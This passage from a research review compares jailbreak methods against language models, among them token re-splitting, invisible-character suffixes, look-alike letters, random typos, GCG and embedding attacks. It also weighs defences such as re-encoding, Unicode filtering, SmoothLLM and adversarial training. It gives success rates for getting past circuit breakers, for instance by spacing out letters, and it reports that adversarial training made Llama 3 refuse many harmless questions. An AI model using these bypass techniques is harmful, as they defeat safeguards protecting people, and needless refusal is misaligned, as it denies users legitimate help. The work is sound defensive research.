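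Changing the baseline matters more. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN scored 0.239 on AdvBench and FFA scored 0.447, both above the tokenization search's 0.214. With either score as the baseline t, unusual splits recover none of the gap. Neither method is a token-substitution attack in the usual sense, but both produce ordinary text, and an attacker who already has them would gain nothing by switching to unusual splits alone.

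On Llama 3, GCG was the strongest of the other attacks on all three sets of requests, so the bounds there still hold after this change. A better token attack could still lower them. The AdvBench bound would reach zero if a longer or better search raised GCG's score from 0.073 to 0.275.

Unusual splits can also strengthen other attacks. On AdvBench, adding them to AutoDAN's prompts closed 57% of the distance between AutoDAN's score and the maximum on OLMo 2. Adding them to GCG's prompts closed 20% of the distance between GCG's score and the maximum on OLMo 2, 4% on Llama 3 and none on Gemma 2.

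### Llama 2 and the limits of search

On Llama 2, invisible suffixes seem at first to recover almost all of the gap. Gao and colleagues reached 98% with these suffixes and listed GCG at 54%, so the bound on the share recovered is 0.44 / 0.46, or 96%.

However, they also list I-GCG and the template-based random search, known as the simple adaptive attack, at 100% on the same model. With either as the baseline, t is 1, so an embedding attack can't do better and there is no gap to recover. With persuasive rewording as the baseline, at 92%, the bound would be 75%. The same result for invisible suffixes can therefore give a bound of 96% or 75%, or leave no gap to recover, depending on the baseline.

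When success rates are near 100%, a few requests can determine the share of the gap recovered. On Mistral-7B, Gao and colleagues list GCG at 92% and measured 100% for invisible suffixes. The bound on the share is then 100%, although the two rates differ by four requests out of 50.

If the 100% figures are right, suitable text exists for all 50 requests, and GCG failed because it didn't find it. The gap between GCG and an embedding attack on those requests then reflects how hard it is to search through tokens, rather than a limit on what text can do. A high recovered share wouldn't show that invisible characters have special power, because their lead over GCG could come from longer suffixes, more search steps or repeated sampling.

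This argument may not hold for other models or stricter tests. I-GCG reached only 44% on Llama 3.1 when Dubey and colleagues tested it. Li and colleagues found a 34-point gap between nanoGCG and PEO on Llama 2 under their two-judge rule, but they didn't test I-GCG or the simple adaptive attack. Nobody has shown that those two attacks would close the gap under the same conditions.

### A hardened model

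Token attacks often fail on models with additional defences, which leaves more room for other attacks. The best-studied example is a version of Llama 3-8B with "circuit breakers", a defence from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They fine-tune the model so that its internal activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. For harmful examples, the training minimizes

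max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

where h_old and h_new are the activations before and after the change, and cos measures how closely their directions match. A further term keeps the activations on harmless examples close to their original values.

In the original evaluation, circuit breakers lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3-8B from 44.5% to 2.5%, and the embedding attack's from 80.4% to 9.6%, so the embedding gap appeared to shrink from about 36 points to 7.

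Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, showed that the embedding attack had been weak. Its step size was hard to set, so they switched to signed gradient steps. It also started from a row of "x" tokens, and the model often kept writing "x" after producing the target opening, so they started from a meaningful sentence instead. These changes raised the success rate to 51.7% without extra computation. When they also generated a reply every five steps, for 20 replies per request, the attack succeeded on every request. They kept the original evaluation script and judge, and their manual checks suggested that the judge wasn't overcounting successes.

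Researchers have improved GCG's results on this model as well. Beyer and colleagues raised its success rate from 2% to 11% by sampling 50 replies instead of one. Geisler and colleagues raised it from 2% to 23% by having the search optimize a judge's ratings of the model's own replies instead of a fixed opening, and they report 50% on a subset of the data.

Hughes and colleagues tested random typos on the same circuit-breaker model. Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded on 52% of 159 HarmBench requests within 10,000 tries, compared with 94% on an undefended Llama model of the same size. Since the target model matches, R can be calculated with m = 52%:

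| Token attack (t) | Embedding attack (e) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one reply: 2.5% | Original version: 9.6% | 697% |
| GCG, one reply: 2.5% | Better steps and starting text: 51.7% | 101% |
| GCG, one reply: 2.5% | The same, with 20 replies: 100% | 51% |
| GCG, 50 replies: 11% | The same, with 20 replies: 100% | 46% |
| GCG with judge ratings: 23% | The same, with 20 replies: 100% | 38% |
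| GCG with judge ratings, on a subset: 50% | The same, with 20 replies: 100% | 4% |

The first row shows the effect of taking e from a poorly tuned attack. The second row compares a single reply to each optimized prompt with up to 10,000 noisy prompts, which is unfair to the other two attacks. The 46% figure is the most reasonable of the six because all three attacks had repeated samples. It is still only a rough estimate, because the studies used different selections of HarmBench requests and different judges, and Hughes and colleagues counted partial answers as successes. The embedding attack also needed only 20 replies to succeed on every request.

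Even so, typed text can do much more against this model than GCG's 2.5% suggests. Schwinn and Geisler mention that other evaluators were getting past circuit breakers by hand, for example by separating the letters or words of the harmful text with spaces, a character edit anyone can type. They give no success rate for this.

The same calculation isn't possible for Cygnet, a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other defences. Zou and colleagues report success rates of 0% for GCG and 7.9% for an embedding attack, while Hughes and colleagues reached 67% with typos after adjusting the system prompt. But the second group attacked Cygnet through the company's interface, which includes undisclosed defences, so the two groups may have tested different systems.

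### Do the attacks exploit the same weakness?

A recovered share compares success rates, so it doesn't show whether two attacks work in the same way or even on the same requests. Suppose that out of 100 requests, a token attack succeeds on numbers 1 to 20 and an embedding attack on numbers 1 to 60. A typed attack that succeeds on 1 to 20 and 61 to 80 has a recovered share of 50%, yet it fails on all 40 requests where the embedding attack succeeds and the token attack doesn't.

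The attacks change the input in different ways. PEO moves each vector so little that the original token remains the nearest one. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjusted embeddings to make replies safer, and their adjusted vectors also always decoded to the original text. They added random noise to the prompt's vectors, measured how a moderation service's harm score for the reply changed, and used the changes to estimate which way to move the vectors. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, this removed nearly all the replies that the service had flagged, usually within two steps. Small movements around a token can therefore push a model towards safe replies as well as harmful ones.

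Random embedding noise can be much larger. In Dubey and colleagues' tests, its length ranged from 6% to 240% of that of the original embeddings, depending on the model. They don't report which tokens were nearest to the noisy vectors, but a rough calculation suggests that the original tokens usually still were. For another token at distance D to become nearer, the noise has to move the vector more than D/2 in that token's direction. On Llama 3.1, the noise was typically 0.016 in any one direction, and was large overall only because there are 4,096 dimensions. Dubey and colleagues' figures imply that a typical embedding has a length of about 0.5. If another token were also 0.5 away, the noise would have to move the vector 0.25 towards it, about 16 times the typical amount.

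Re-splitting and typos instead replace a token's vector with those of other tokens. However, the model's early layers often reassemble a split word. If the result differs slightly from the intact word's representation, a re-split could affect later layers much as a small change to the original embedding does. This is a guess that none of these studies tested.

The attacks' effects on replies give some support to the idea that they exploit a shared weakness. Beyer and colleagues found that optimizing with GCG made Llama 3.1 refuse less often but didn't make its other replies much more harmful. The version of GCG that uses judge ratings showed almost the same pattern, although it doesn't rely only on a fixed opening. The splitting search, the invisible-suffix search and most embedding attacks also try to make the model begin by agreeing. But attacks designed to prevent refusals would have this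 in common even if they changed different things inside the model. Random typos and random embedding noise are more informative because neither aims for a particular opening.

Success rates across models are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Beyer and colleagues found that embedding attacks and plain requests both predicted how well a set of attacks that need more compute would work on a model. The correlation with the full set reached 0.87, and the rank correlation 0.94. But this doesn't require a common mechanism, because a model with little safety training will tend to fail every kind of test, and the plain requests were predictive even though they contained no attack.

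*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, trained to withstand changes to their embeddings. It proves an upper bound on their error under token attacks, and the bound gets lower as the embedding changes used in training get larger. So, at least in this simplified setting, training against embedding changes also protects against token attacks.

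Other results suggest the attacks are not interchangeable. Dubey and colleagues list eight combinations of model and request in which random noise worked within 14 tries, while five other methods failed in 20 tries. The five included I-GCG, appended vectors and attacks that edit the model's internals. Most of the requests were for personal medical or financial advice, where the line between a safe and an unsafe reply is unclear, so some of the difference may come from how the judge scored the replies.

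Circuit breakers also seem to change which requests are hard. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by difficulty for each model, and the circuit-breaker model's ranking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with those of other models, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. The same typos may therefore succeed on different models for different reasons.

Combinations of attacks are harder to interpret. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN combined with unusual splits scored 0.670, well above the sum of their separate scores (0.453). The two attacks may exploit different weaknesses, but a single weakness could produce the same result if the model stops refusing only past some threshold and each attack alone usually pushes it part of the way there.

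The evidence is consistent with many different changes to the input being able to weaken the same refusal behaviour. It doesn't show that they do so through the same internal mechanism, and we can't determine that from attack success rates.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would run all the attacks on the same open-weight models and requests. The models should come from several families and include at least one hardened model and its undefended original. The attacks should include random and optimized changes at each level of access.

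| What the attacker changes | Random changes | Optimized changes |
|---|---|---|
| Typed characters | Typos; invisible suffixes | Searched invisible suffixes and typos |
| How the request is split | Random splits | Searched splits |
| Tokens added to the request | Random suffixes | I-GCG and GCG with judge ratings |
| Vectors | Embedding noise | PEO and appended vectors |

Comparing random attacks removes most of the difference in search quality. If embedding noise beats random typos, splits and suffixes at every strength, free vectors probably have an advantage beyond easier optimization. If the embedding attacks do better only in the right-hand column, their advantage probably comes from easier optimization. Repeating the plain request would show how much of each result comes from sampling alone.

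Every attack should have the same budget of computation, B, to spend on T search steps and N replies:

T × (cost of a step) + N × (cost of a reply) ≤ B

Each attack could divide the budget however worked best on a separate set of requests. Testing several values of B would show whether token and text attacks catch up with more time. The final replies should use the same temperature and length limit. Two judge models should score them, and people who don't know which attack produced each reply should check a sample from every attack.

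Researchers would need to report two results for the token attacks, one for any sequence of token IDs and one for sequences that typed text can produce. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* could filter for typed text and record the computation used, and it includes GCG, Best-of-N and an embedding attack. Its list of attacks doesn't include the searches for unusual splits or invisible suffixes, so the researchers would have to add those.

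Measuring R precisely takes many requests because R is a ratio of two differences. Suppose the token, intermediate and embedding attacks succeed on 26%, 36% and 46% of 320 requests, the number Li and colleagues used from HarmBench. The recovered share is then 50%, but if the errors in the three rates are independent, the 95% margin is about 32 points either way, so the true share could be from 18% to 82%. Using the same requests for every attack should narrow this somewhat, because a request that is easy for one attack is often easy for another. Halving the margin would take about four times as many requests. The researchers should always report m, t and e next to R, and leave R out when the gap could be zero.

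To test for a common weakness, researchers should also record which requests each attack succeeds on and what happens inside the model. One method Dubey and colleagues tested finds and removes a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal, and it got harmful replies to 92% of requests on Llama 3.1. Researchers could measure how far each successful typo, split or embedding change moves the activations along that direction, then restore the original value and see whether the model refuses again. If this brought back refusals for all the attacks, that would be strong evidence that they exploit the same weakness. If it worked for embedding attacks but not for typos or splits, the attacks would have different causes even where their success rates were equal.

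## Which defences work, and does training against embedding attacks carry over?

A server can stop re-splitting attacks by turning the input back into text and tokenizing it again. Character edits are harder to stop because they are part of the text, and filters that remove them also damage some ordinary writing. Training against embedding attacks makes models much harder to attack with GCG, but the main papers on it report no results for re-splitting or character edits.

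### Decoding and re-encoding the input

A server that accepts token IDs can decode them to text and run its own tokenizer on the result. The model then receives the canonical split, whichever split the attacker sent.

Geh and colleagues call this the obvious defence but argue that it is incomplete when several tokens share a spelling, as with the two IDs for "q" in Gemma 2.

Duplicate tokens, which are different IDs that decode to the same text, don't defeat the defence. If an attacker sends any of the IDs for "q", the server decodes it to "q", and the tokenizer then encodes that as the ID it always uses. This discards the caller's choice of ID, as the defence is meant to do.

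Counting duplicates in pairs, as Geh and colleagues do, may also overstate how common they are. A group of n tokens with the same spelling contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a single group of about 790 tokens, less than 1% of Llama 3's vocabulary, could account for nearly all of the model's 309,862 pairs.

Re-encoding discards information that some honest callers need. A token that contains only part of an emoji's bytes usually becomes a replacement symbol when decoded alone, so the model receives different text. Reinforcement learning requires the exact tokens the model chose, and Geh and colleagues point out that users may need token-level access for fine-tuning. A host could allow token IDs for those jobs and re-encode everything sent to its chat service.

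Rejecting every input that changes when decoded and re-encoded would be too strict, because models sometimes write non-canonical tokens themselves, and these may be sent back as part of the conversation. The host has to re-encode the input for the chat model as well as for any safety classifier, or the classifier will get canonical tokens while the chat model still gets the attacker's split. The encoder must also treat the spellings of control tokens as ordinary text, or fake turn markers will survive.

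Someone who runs the weights can simply skip this step. Re-encoding also does nothing against character edits, which already arrive in canonical form.

### Normalizing and filtering characters

Unicode normalization converts different ways of storing the same character into one. For example, "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent, and the NFC form stores both as the single code point. A stronger form, NFKC, also turns full-width letters and joined letters such as "ﬁ" into ordinary ones.

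Neither form removes zero-width characters or turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones. A separate filter can delete invisible and control characters. The table shows what each step does to the disguised versions of "cat" from earlier, plus one in full-width letters.

| Disguise | After NFKC | After deleting invisible and control characters |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | unchanged | cat |
| Variation selector | unchanged | cat |
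| Right-to-left override | unchanged | tac |
| Extra letter and backspace | unchanged | caxt |
| Cyrillic "а" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Full-width letters | cat | unchanged |

The filter deletes the override and backspace characters but leaves the letters in their stored order, so the model receives a misspelling. Both steps leave ordinary typos unchanged.

Many of the deleted characters have legitimate uses. Persian uses a zero-width character inside words, and several Indian scripts use such characters to choose letter forms. Family emoji are made of individual people linked by zero-width joiners, so a filter that deletes the joiners would split them into separate emoji. Variation selectors choose between forms of Chinese characters, including some in Japanese names. NFKC can also change the meaning of text, since it turns x² into x2.

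Narrower rules do less damage. Unicode allows only one variation selector after a character, and only some characters can take one. A filter enforcing these rules would delete the 800-selector suffixes used in the invisible-character attack described earlier but leave emoji intact.

Look-alike letters are harder to defend against. Converting every Cyrillic look-alike to a Latin letter would corrupt Russian text. Flagging words that mix alphabets catches "cat" with a Cyrillic "а" but misses "сор", which looks like the English word "cop" but is entirely Cyrillic. It can also flag harmless text, such as the Russian "SIM-карта" (SIM card).

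### Random edits as a defence

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence that makes several copies of a prompt and randomly edits characters in each. The edits insert characters, replace scattered characters or replace one continuous block. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides which replies are harmful. If most are harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

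Robey and colleagues' defence relies on GCG suffixes failing after small changes. When they inserted random characters amounting to 10% of a suffix's length, or replaced a block of that size, GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell below 1%. The defence edits the whole prompt because the suffix's starting point is unknown.

If each of N copies independently has a probability α of producing a harmless reply, the vote blocks the attack with probability

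P = Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the N copies. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common among the copies. With ten copies, it blocks the attack 99.4% of the time when α = 0.8, but only 15% of the time when α = 0.3, so in the second case the attack succeeds more often than it would on a single copy.

Robey and colleagues estimate α by assuming that a suffix fails once k of its characters change. Suppose a 200-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix that fails after five changes. Replacing 10% of the prompt changes about ten characters of the suffix on average, and at least five in about 99% of copies. They acknowledge that a sharp cutoff is a simplification.

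Fluent jailbreaks have no fragile suffix for SmoothLLM to break. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreaks in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios, and tried them on six open-weight models with and without SmoothLLM. The average success rate was 13.3% without the defence and 15.2% with it. The rate rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1. The rise on Phi-4 is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is the most extreme of many comparisons. The jailbreaks were not adapted to the defence.

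Random edits can also make ordinary prompts unreadable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, a 2024 paper that proposes paraphrasing prompts instead, makes this objection. Robey and colleagues, however, describe the loss in performance on ordinary prompts as small but not negligible. Using ten copies of a prompt also means the model must generate ten replies.

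Robey and colleagues tested GCG, two other attacks that search for or generate suffixes, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. None of these attacks re-splits a request or relies on random typos. SmoothLLM works on text, so it would undo any re-split. It would probably also disrupt invisible suffixes found by search, if they are as fragile as GCG's.

SmoothLLM defends a model by adding much the same random typos that Best-of-N jailbreaking uses to attack it. Its majority vote should still help, because noisy prompts that had worked once worked again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. If each of ten copies of a prompt had that chance independently, most of the replies would be harmful 0.1% to 28% of the time. SmoothLLM's extra noise could change these odds, and an attacker can keep trying.

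### Training on varied splits

A developer can also train the model to behave consistently however its input is split. In the experiments on questions about letters described earlier, Steger and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the splits:

- **StochasTok**, an existing method, picks a token at random, replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text, and repeats.
- **StochasTok-Uni** decides how many times to split each token in the same way, then chooses evenly among all the splits of that token with that number of cuts.
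- **Uniform-K** chooses evenly among all tokenizations of the whole text at a given distance from the canonical one.

StochasTok can't produce some splits, such as [re, vol, ution] for "revolution", because it would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. StochasTok-Uni can produce this split, but it still cuts only inside canonical tokens. Uniform-K can also produce tokens that cross canonical boundaries, such as "peng" in [peng, uin] when the canonical split is [p, enguin].

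The table shows how many points of accuracy each model gained or lost when the test questions were split into tokens at random. The models are listed by the average number of extra cuts per token in training. The canonically trained model lost 29.8 points.

| Training splits | 0.1 cuts | 0.5 cuts | 1 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| StochasTok-Uni | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
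| Uniform-K | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

With enough cuts, all three methods nearly eliminate the loss, and the trained model costs no more to run.

The methods differ more when an attacker searches for the worst split. The model trained with Uniform-K kept most of its accuracy under this search. Steger and colleagues attribute part of its advantage over StochasTok to more even sampling, but an experiment in their appendix suggests that a wider range of possible splits was the cause instead. When they widened StochasTok's range without making the sampling even, accuracy under attack improved. Making the sampling even without widening the range made no significant difference.

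Even the wider range helped only against stronger searches, which started from a random tokenization or considered changing up to four tokens at a time. Uniform sampling therefore seems to help in the worst case by leaving fewer splits that the model has never seen.

Varying the splits in pretraining gave further protection. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch and then fine-tuned it with Uniform-K on spelling tasks. Its accuracy under attack was 43% after canonical pretraining and 71% after varied pretraining. Some of that gain came from a general improvement at the tasks, since accuracy without an attack also rose, from 74% to 86%.

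However, varied pretraining made the model worse at predicting canonical text. Its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from 29.8 to 53.1 on canonical text, though it fell from 475 to 30 on split text. The model had to learn to write unusual splits as well as read them. Fine-tuning can avoid this by splitting the question but keeping the answer canonical.

Changing how the prompt's examples were tokenized helped even without training. Steger and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model five solved questions before each new one. The search cut accuracy from 83.8% to 18.8% when the examples were tokenized canonically, and from 89.6% to 51.0% when they were tokenized with StochasTok-Uni.

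They also offer a theoretical argument, which is weaker than the experiments. For a simplified one-layer model, they bound how far the output can move when an attacker changes at most k tokens:

γ = C · ‖W‖ · √(2k)

Here ‖W‖ is the size of the embedding table and C depends on the model's other weights. The proof assumes all other tokens keep their positions. Changing [s, loth] to [slot, h] meets this assumption, but changing [cat] to [c, at] shifts every later token by one position. The bound therefore doesn't cover most re-splits.

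All these experiments measure whether the model gives the right answer, not whether it refuses. Safety training on varied splits would need to pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with normal answers, or the model might learn to refuse anything with an unusual split. Training only on harmless questions could help an attacker by making the model better at reading split requests.

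### Training against embedding attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training and teaching it to respond safely. Using GCG for this is slow because each attack takes many passes through the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses embedding attacks instead. Its method, CAT, needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes.

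For each harmful request x, CAT takes ten steps to find a change δ to the request's vectors that makes a harmful reply more likely. It limits the change at each position to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. It then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

L = −log p(safe reply | x + δ) + log p(harmful reply | x + δ) − log p(normal reply | normal prompt)

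The first two terms make the safe reply more likely and the harmful one less likely under attack. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xhonneux and colleagues report that this training substantially improved resistance to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They also tested attacks adapted to the target model and attacks that put examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

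*MIXAT* (2025) compares CAT with a mixed method that applies embedding attacks to both plain requests and persuasive rewordings of them. The table shows success rates on Llama 3-8B for 40 HarmBench requests. TAP, like PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

| Attack | No defence | CAT | Training on rewordings only | Mixed training | Mixed training plus GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
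| Plain request | 25% | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Persuasive rewording | 45% | 30% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one of these | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 15% |

CAT, which trains against embedding attacks, also helped against GCG, even though it never trained on suffixes. It gave no protection against PAIR or TAP on this model. Training only on rewordings helped against PAIR and TAP but not GCG.

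With 40 requests, each one changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The results also vary between runs. Three runs of PAIR against a CAT-trained version of Zephyr-7B had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%.

Some of the protection probably comes from the model refusing more often in general. On 250 harmless questions designed to expose excessive refusals, Llama 3 answered 98% before the training, 48% after CAT and 40% after mixed training.

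### Would it protect against splits and typos?

The main comparison in *MIXAT* doesn't include re-splitting, invisible or look-alike characters, or random typos, and Xhonneux and colleagues don't name them among their attacks either. The released models would be well suited to testing these attacks, but for now we have to reason from the ones the researchers did try.

Re-splits and typos lie outside the inputs that CAT trains on, because CAT moves each vector only a small amount and keeps the number of vectors the same. Splitting "cat" into [c, at] replaces one vector with two others, which are usually much further from the original than CAT's limit allows.

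CAT could still offer protection, because it reduced the success of GCG suffixes, which also add vectors outside this range. Like GCG suffixes, invisible suffixes found by search follow an intact request and make a chosen opening to the reply more likely, so CAT may well weaken them too. Its effect on re-splits is less clear, because training on small changes to the intact word might help only if the model reassembles the split word into something close to it.

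A model that strongly resists GCG can still fail when attacked with thousands of noisy prompts, such as prompts with typos, as the model with circuit breakers did.

More determined attackers could also do better than these tests suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues criticize tests that run standard attacks such as GCG and TAP on a small budget, which is largely how CAT and mixed training were tested.

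A more direct approach would be to train on randomly split or misspelled requests alongside the rewordings, which is possible because the mixed method can start from any altered prompt. Producing these requests would take little compute because it doesn't require running the model, whereas adding GCG suffixes increased the training time for Llama 3-8B from under two hours to almost 13.

### Models that read bytes

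Byte-level models read text one byte at a time and have no larger tokens, so each string has only one possible sequence and an attacker cannot re-split it. For example, "cat" is always 99, 97, 116.

Models that read bytes instead of tokens usually have to process longer input, since a token of English text often covers several bytes. Some designs reduce this by grouping bytes inside the model. If a separate program chose the groups, an attacker who controlled it might be able to regroup a request's bytes, much as attackers re-split tokens today.

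Character edits still work on byte-level models. Replacing the "a" in "cat" with its Cyrillic look-alike changes the bytes from 99, 97, 116 to 99, 208, 176, 116. A typo may disrupt the input less than with BPE, because changing "cat" to "cst" alters one of three bytes instead of replacing one token with three. But HotFlip's edits caused errors in a classifier that also took individual characters as input, so removing the tokenizer doesn't make a model robust to spelling changes.

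A byte-level model would receive almost the same input from an invisible suffix as current models whose tokenizers already split variation selectors into single bytes. It would also look up a vector for each byte, so anyone with the weights could still replace those vectors in an embedding attack.
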